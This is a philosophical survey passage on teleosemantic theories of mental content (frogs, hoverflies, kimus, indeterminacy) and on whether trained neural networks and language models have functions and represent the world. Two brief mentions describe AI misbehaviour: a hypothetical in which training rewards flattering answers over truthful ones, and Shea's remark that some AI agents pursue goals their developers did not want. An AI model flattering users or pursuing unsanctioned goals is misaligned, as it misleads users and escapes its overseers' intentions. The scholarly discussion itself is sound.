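Millikan looks at the consumer, the mechanism that uses the visual state. Its job is to feed the frog, and it has succeeded only when there was food where the frog snapped. So the state means that there is frog food there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it. She treats Fred Dretske's example of marine bacteria the same way. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards the oxygen-poor water they need, and a bar magnet can draw them up to their deaths. The systems that use the magnet's pull need it to point towards less oxygen, so it represents that direction rather than magnetic north.

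Karen Neander looked at the producer instead. In her view, a simple perceptual state represents whatever the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrients, so its visual system can't have been selected to respond to them, and the state must mean something like "small, dark and moving". A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so Neander denied that it has made an error. Her theory still allows for errors, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

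Each theory has trouble assigning exactly the content its author wanted. The frog's visual system responds to specks only by responding to light on the retina, so Neander needs a reason why the state doesn't represent the light. She proposed that the system was selected for responding to light only as a means of responding to specks, but several critics think this fails. Millikan has the opposite problem. A male hoverfly has a mechanism for detecting females, and she held that it represents female hoverflies. Neander objected that chasing a female contributed to the mechanism's success only if she was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's theory then seems to imply that a male misrepresents whenever he chases a female that is infertile or will die before laying eggs.

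Millikan replied that an icon can represent only what its producer is sensitive to, and that a male hoverfly has no natural signs of fertility to go on. But Manolo Martínez has shown that, if being sensitive to something just means correlating with it, the male's detector is sensitive to fertility, because it fires more often than chance when fertile females are present. David Papineau suggested limiting the content to what the consumer needs for the job it does on its own, which for the frog's tongue is catching flying insects. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why that job isn't catching *non-poisonous* flying insects, since no other part of the frog keeps it from eating poisonous ones. So Millikan has a principled reason to say that the frog represents food rather than specks, but not yet a good reason to rule out more specific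 contents, such as non-poisonous food.

### Predators that nobody recognises

Paul Pietroski (1992) invented a case in which Millikan's answer seems even stranger. The kimus are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red. Predators called snorfs happen to hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means something like "no snorfs this way", and the kimus don't represent red at all. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimus would walk over to it.

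Millikan accepts this counterintuitive result rather than explaining it away. She argues that what a state represents needn't be what causes it, because a tortoise can represent food even though nutritional value can't affect its eyes. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at flowers. Millikan's reply shows that a represented property needn't be visible. But it doesn't make her description of the kimus any more useful, since anyone who wanted to predict where they would go would look for red things, not for places without snorfs.

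Withrington's forthcoming paper *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* argues that the problem also arises for real animals. Vervet monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard call, and Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* uses such calls to illustrate how consumers' behaviour determines content. Withrington points out that running into the trees helped only when the leopard was hungry or had cubs to feed, so the call should mean "hungry leopard or leopard with cubs", although vervets can't tell which leopards are hungry. Spix's disc-winged bats call to their group-mates from inside the rolled leaves where they roost, and biologists who study them take the calls to give the roost's location. But roosts are valuable partly because they protect bats from predators, so on Millikan's theory the calls should also mean that the place is safe. Withrington also finds Millikan inconsistent,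 since she accepts "no snorfs" for the kimus but rejects "fertile female" for the hoverfly.

Withrington proposes combining the two approaches. A signal would represent a condition only if the condition both made the receiver's response beneficial and was among the signal's normal causes. Common marmosets, for example, have a call they make when they see insects but not fruit. Insects are an important source of protein, but protein as such doesn't prompt the call, so the call means insects. This works well for marmosets, which can tell insects from fruit. It is less clear that the proposal would work for the frog, since a pellet triggers its tongue just as an insect does.

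### Living with indeterminacy

No solution to the indeterminacy problem has won general agreement. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that the existing accounts all fail and offers a new one based on explanation. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that Millikan's theory leaves content indeterminate, which she denies, and proposes that a state represents a whole cluster of properties that regularly occur together. Millikan allows some indeterminacy in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, where she holds that it is often unclear exactly what selection favoured, but that the unclarity is local and most contents are determinate within fairly narrow limits. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes her 2023 discussion of the frog as a different take from her earlier one.

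Bergman thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem. On his view, the frog's state means both that there is a speck and that there is an insect, and nothing makes either one its only content. The two are compatible, and each describes a way the present occasion can resemble those when ancestral frogs succeeded. A pellet is a speck but not an insect, so the resemblance is partial and the state is partly correct. Bergman compares this to vague words such as "tall", which are useful even though nothing settles exactly who is tall.

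One of his arguments is that the two sides can't agree on the right answer for the frog, and that the best explanation is that there isn't one. Their disagreement is weak evidence, because each side may prefer the answer its own theory gives. Withrington claims that people who study animal behaviour largely agree, and describe frogs as recognising prey, not specks or nutrients. Still, indeterminacy seems acceptable in a frog, since we can fully explain its behaviour once we know what triggers the state and why snapping was useful. It would be much worse if human thoughts were indeterminate in the same way. Bergman argues that they aren't, because we use our beliefs in inferences, and the theory depends on him being right.

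### Is this really truth?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more basic objection. They grant that selection can explain why a frog's inner states respond to flies and guide its tongue towards them, but they deny that this gives the states truth conditions. A state can have the function of guiding a response, they argue, without also having the function of representing things as being a certain way. They conclude that simple minds are directed at the world but have no content, and that content arises only with social practices such as making claims.

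Mann and Pain reply that the objection misdescribes Millikan's theory. It assumes that she starts with a natural correlation, like the one between a tree's rings and its age, and adds a function to it. Tree rings can't be false, and it is hard to see how giving them a function would change that. Millikan's mapping rules instead specify what a signal is *supposed* to correspond to, given how its producer and consumer evolved together, so a signal can fail to correspond to it. Mann and Pain add that critics who think truth requires more than this rarely say what else it requires. They suspect that the dispute is partly verbal, because Hutto and Myin accept nearly the same account of how the frog works and merely decline to call its states true or false.

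The philosopher John Haugeland thought that biological accounts of meaning were missing a commitment to getting things right. He imagined birds living among butterflies, some of them poisonous, where most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds avoid yellow butterflies, but they also reject a generally edible kind with red and green stripes, because the stripes set off the same detector. Haugeland argued that biology gives no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow. Mann and Pain answer that the commitment he required might itself be a matter of proper functions. Millikan could also give a more direct answer. On her theory, the birds' state means "poisonous" rather than "yellow", because avoiding a butterfly helped only when it was poisonous, so the whole species is wrong about the striped ones.

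The reply to Hutto and Myin therefore succeeds, provided that the signals have determinate contents. Mann and Pain say that the frog's signal is true of a fly and false of a shadow, which assumes that it doesn't just mean "small, dark and moving". Their claim is harder to maintain if, as Bergman proposes, a signal can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another, because then it isn't simply true or false. Bergman suggests that for representations in general, being correct may not be the same as being true. If so, Hutto and Myin are partly right, at least about frogs.

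They also argue that content must include how someone thinks of a thing. Mann and Pain illustrate this with Fred, who doesn't know that Mark Twain is his neighbour Sam Clemens. He is only mildly interested when he reads that Twain has died, but he is upset when the grocer later tells him that Clemens has died. His two beliefs have the same truth condition but affect him very differently. Mann and Pain explain the difference without giving the beliefs different contents. They use an idea from Millikan's later work, the *unicept*, which is a mental structure that a thinker uses to keep track of one thing. Fred has two unicepts for the same man, and only one is linked to his memories of his neighbour, so only the belief that uses it upsets him. This explains Fred's behaviour, but it means accepting that the grocer gave him a new belief without telling him anything he didn't already believe.

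## Do trained neural networks have functions and content on this theory?

Millikan's definition of a proper function applies to anything with the right kind of history, living or not. Artificial neural networks may have such a history, since training changes a network according to how well it performs, so people who ask whether a language model's internal states are about anything turn to her book. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), for instance, cites the book as an influential answer to a challenge of Fodor's. The paper takes its response to Swampman from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose later theory relaxes the evolutionary requirements. Millikan did not make these applications to AI herself.

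### From training to functions

A neural network calculates outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in a vast amount of existing text and measuring how wrong each prediction is. An algorithm called *gradient descent* repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes.

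Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody programmed the board or the rules into it, yet it developed an internal state that tracks the position of the pieces and helps it predict legal moves. In Millikan's terms, the network's earlier layers produce this state and its later layers consume it. Gradient descent built up the state because it lowered the error, so the state is arguably *for* tracking the board.

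Any function a network gets from training is probably not a direct proper function, because direct proper functions require ancestors. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights and copies nothing. Each new value of a weight does depend on the old value, much as a photocopy depends on its original, but that doesn't seem to be enough for copying. A rock's shape today depends on its shape yesterday in the same way, and we don't want to say that every lasting object is a copy of itself.

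A better reply is that Millikan counts a rewarded behaviour as a copy of earlier ones, so perhaps each activation of the board state is a copy of earlier activations. But an animal repeats a rewarded behaviour because it has already led to a reward. Gradient descent strengthens an activation if a stronger one *would have* reduced the error, whether or not the activation had helped so far.

The board state could get a function in at least four other ways. One is through the designers' intentions, since a tool inherits a function from its maker's purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems have undergone selection at least to the degree that other artefacts have, because their developers make so many design choices. This plausibly gives the model as a whole a function. The designers' intentions are a weaker reason to think the board state has one, since nobody planned that state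 and developers generally don't know what internal states a network will end up with.

The training procedure is a more promising source. Programmers copy gradient descent from one project to the next because the networks it produced before were useful, so the procedure itself has a direct function. That function is relational, since the procedure is supposed to produce a network that does well at whatever task the data and the error measure set. Given Othello records, the task is to produce a network that predicts Othello moves. The procedure does this by building internal states such as the board state, which therefore has the derived function of helping to predict moves. This argument extrapolates from Millikan's treatment of the chameleon and the sea otter. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes a similar chain from a language model to gradient descent, then to the humans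 who optimised the algorithm, and then to evolution. The post treats such a chain as unnecessary for a theory of meaning, but Millikan's theory needs something like it.

Garson's retention theory offers a third option, since it gives a function to anything kept over its rivals because of its effects. Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to this in a later blog post on their paper, writing that internal states which help a model give true answers persist through training because of the information they carry. But rivals are hard to find in a neural network, because gradient descent keeps every weight and changes its value, whereas a brain may keep one synapse and eliminate another. You could say that possible internal states compete for the network's limited capacity, but then you have to say which states belong to the same population, and that is at least as hard as it is for synapses.

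Finally, developers copy whole models. They drop the versions that do poorly and install the successful ones on many machines. A copied file of weights is a reproduction in Millikan's sense, because different weights in the original would have meant different weights in the copy. If the board state is part of why developers copied the model, then the board states in the copies have a direct function. This, too, is an extrapolation from her definitions. Oddly, the board state in the original wouldn't have this function, though it is identical to those in the copies. The copies would also contain states that contributed nothing to the model's success, and these would have no function, like the thumping of the heart.

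A model's function can differ depending on which of these routes it comes from. Suppose developers want truthful answers, but the people who score the answers prefer flattery. A flattering answer is a failure if the function comes from the designers' intentions, but a success on the retention theory, because training rewarded flattery. If the function comes from the training procedure, the answer may be both, because the procedure has the function of producing high-scoring models and, by doing that, useful ones.

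For someone who accepts Millikan's definitions, the training procedure seems the best source of a network's functions, because appealing to it requires no new kind of function and covers internal states that nobody foresaw. It is therefore fairly easy to argue that trained networks have functions. It is harder to determine whether these functions give a network's states any content about the world.

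### Can a model trained on text represent the world?

The main obstacle is text-boundedness, as Williams (2025) calls it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replaces one of the speakers. It can send a sensible reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word to one. A model that has only processed text seems to be in the same position.

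Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can escape it. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. They argue that the first condition is easy to meet because people write about the world they live in. Their text therefore carries information about that world, and a model trained on the text is indirectly causally connected to the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. Williams sees a significant hurdle here because people often use a word when the thing it refers to is absent, long gone or fictional.

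The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word seems to concern only language. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that language models can meet it, relying mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which follows the initial *pre-training* on text. People rank several answers to the same prompt by criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Since truthfulness depends on how things are, they argue, the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. They added that worked examples in a prompt could set a temporary standard of the same kind and, more speculatively, that pre-training alone might be enough where the text records a game.

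The revised version turns this last suggestion into a separate argument from pre-training. The blog post describes this argument as the more tentative of the two and most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. The revised paper also describes a model that gets the same weights as a trained one without a learning history. Its outputs might look meaningful, but nothing would make some of them correct and others incorrect. Even brief fine-tuning (further training on a narrower goal) would begin to change that. In another of the paper's cases, a model is only pre-trained but happens to end up with exactly the same weights as a fully trained one. Its states then represent only what pre-training alone could make them represent. So two models that answer every question identically can differ in what their states are about, as you and Swampman do.

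Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that human feedback is too marginal to determine whether a model has content. Models were already impressive before developers applied it, and their performance is what made us ask whether they have content. He also doubts that pre-training can give a model content, since a model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words refer to nothing.

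The complaint that fine-tuning is marginal has become weaker because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, fine-tuning now matters much more to what models can do. The complaint also doesn't fit Millikan's theory very well, since a thing's function depends on which past effects explain why it is there, not on how much work went into producing it. But Grindrod's point does limit Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, because human feedback can give a truth-related function only to the states that it built up or preserved because they led to true answers. A state from pre-training that survived merely because nothing disturbed it gained no new function.

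### Facts, words or beliefs?

Researchers have found that the internal organisation of language models often resembles the organisation of things in the world. In one experiment that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues gave three models prompts containing colour words. They found a modest but statistically significant match between the pattern of similarities among the models' internal states and that among the colours.

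Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for representation, because matches of this kind are extremely easy to find. The system must also exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. Rats, for example, have cells that are active in particular places, and the connections between the cells mirror the distances between the places. The cells are a good candidate for a map because, in several models of route-planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short way to its goal. The colour result could have a less interesting explanation. People may use the names of similar colours in similar ways, and the model may be exploiting those similarities in use. Williams considers it a live empirical possibility that text-only models represent the world, but doesn't think these experiments have shown that they do.

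Millikan's theory imposes much the same requirement, since a bee's dance has its content because the workers' success depended on a mapping. Othello-GPT does well by this standard. The evidence suggests that the board positions encoded in such networks affect their predictions, and under the rules, whether a move is legal depends on the position. A Normal explanation of why the later layers predicted well would therefore mention the position. The position follows from the list of moves, so one could object that the state might equally represent a complicated fact about the list. But that fact is worth tracking only because it determines where the pieces are.

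Most text isn't like this. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model reduces its error by giving some probability to "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra. The model needs to match what people write, and it matches the facts only as far as people write the truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. It also holds that fine-tuning redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of a model's outputs.

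Millikan's treatment of the frog gives some support to the claim about beliefs. She could say that the frog's visual state means food and not specks because swallowing a pellet never fed a frog. But if the people ranking answers all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the false answer "Sydney" earns the model the same reward as a true answer would. The model's success therefore seems to have depended on agreement with the raters.

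This is a serious problem for the argument from human feedback, but it doesn't apply equally to all training. Raters who look up the answers will reward fewer shared mistakes. If the task is to write a program and a computer tests whether it works, nobody's belief about the program affects the score. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models whose training combines images, language and movement. At least some of these models' states persist because they help choose actions that change the world in the intended way, which is much closer to the frog's situation.

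A neural network needs the right training to represent the world, even if it has a camera or a body. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, doesn't represent the world even though it processes images. They say the same of the language model in SayCan, a system that turns spoken requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model.

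### Is the connection to the world borrowed?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is real selection but denies that it gives a language model any contact with the world. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world selects among frogs. A language model succeeds by producing language that people approve of, so its connection to the world comes from those people, who know about the world. In animals, he argues, the creature that represents is also the one whose survival is at stake, whereas training separates the two.

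To illustrate the difference, he imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and things weigh much less. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

The Mars example doesn't show that the model's states lack content. An animal whose surroundings change may keep responding in the old way, and on Millikan's theory that is a typical case of misrepresentation. In biology, too, the creature that represents can be different from what survives. Worker honeybees seldom reproduce, so the benefit of an accurate dance shows up in the colony's survival. Cojocariu also compares a language model to a map that someone drew from other maps without visiting the terrain. But such a map is still a map of the terrain and can be wrong about it.

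His stronger point, that the people who provide feedback judge language by their own beliefs, is close to the ICML paper's objection. He draws a broader conclusion from it because he thinks a connection to the world requires felt, personal encounters with things. Millikan's theory does not require this, so someone who accepts it can agree that human feedback is a poor guide to the facts without agreeing that only experience could provide a better one.

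If a model's states have content, we may not be able to put it into words easily. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that states with such an unusual training history might track features of the world that no human concept picks out. We describe a frog's state as "food" or "speck" because we have those words, but every familiar description might be wrong for a state inside a language model.

### The words a model produces

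Grindrod applies Millikan's account of public language to argue that a model's outputs could be meaningful even if none of its internal states are. On that account, a word's meaning depends on its lineage, not on what a particular speaker has in mind. Language models learn from a huge record of past uses, and Grindrod thinks they become sensitive to the purposes that shaped those uses, so a word's stabilizing function partly explains why the model produces it. By contrast, if an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence, the ant hasn't said anything, because nothing about English explains the trail's shape.

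He doesn't extend this to a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, since its analysis is too shallow to capture why people used the words. But Millikan's definition of copying seems easier to satisfy. The simple program's words also come from earlier English words, and would have been different if those had been different. A photocopied sentence still means what the original meant, even though the photocopier understands nothing. So the words of both the simple program and language models are probably meaningful on her theory, which makes the conclusion about language models more secure but less impressive.

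The conclusion still matters because it means a chatbot's statement can be false in the ordinary way. If a chatbot produces "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the sentence is false by the rules of English, whatever the internal state that produced it represents. Expressions such as "that" remain difficult. People often settle what "that" refers to by pointing or by what they intend, and Grindrod accepts that the usual alternatives to intentions rely on gestures, tone of voice and other cues that a language model has little access to.

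### Whose purposes?

Even if a network has functions and its states have content, its purposes may not be its own. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of a paper in *Mind & Language*, agrees that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but holds that these purposes are imposed from outside, whereas living things act for purposes of their own. He thinks this is true even of AI agents that have begun to pursue goals their developers didn't want. The difference between AI agents and living things doesn't depend on what they are made of. Shea sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop purposes of their own, and he thinks people can choose to keep building them as tools instead.

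Millikan's definitions don't draw this distinction. Hearts and can openers both have proper functions, although a can opener's purpose comes from the people who make it. Someone who wanted to draw the distinction in her terms could compare the sea otter's learning mechanism with gradient descent. The otter's mechanism is part of the otter and exists because it helped earlier otters survive, whereas gradient descent isn't part of the network it trains, and engineers keep using it because it is useful to them.

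This difference could matter a lot for how we should treat AI systems, but content doesn't seem to depend on it. If beekeepers had bred bees for the accuracy of their dances, the purpose of the dances would have come partly from outside the hive, but a dance could still misrepresent where the nectar is.
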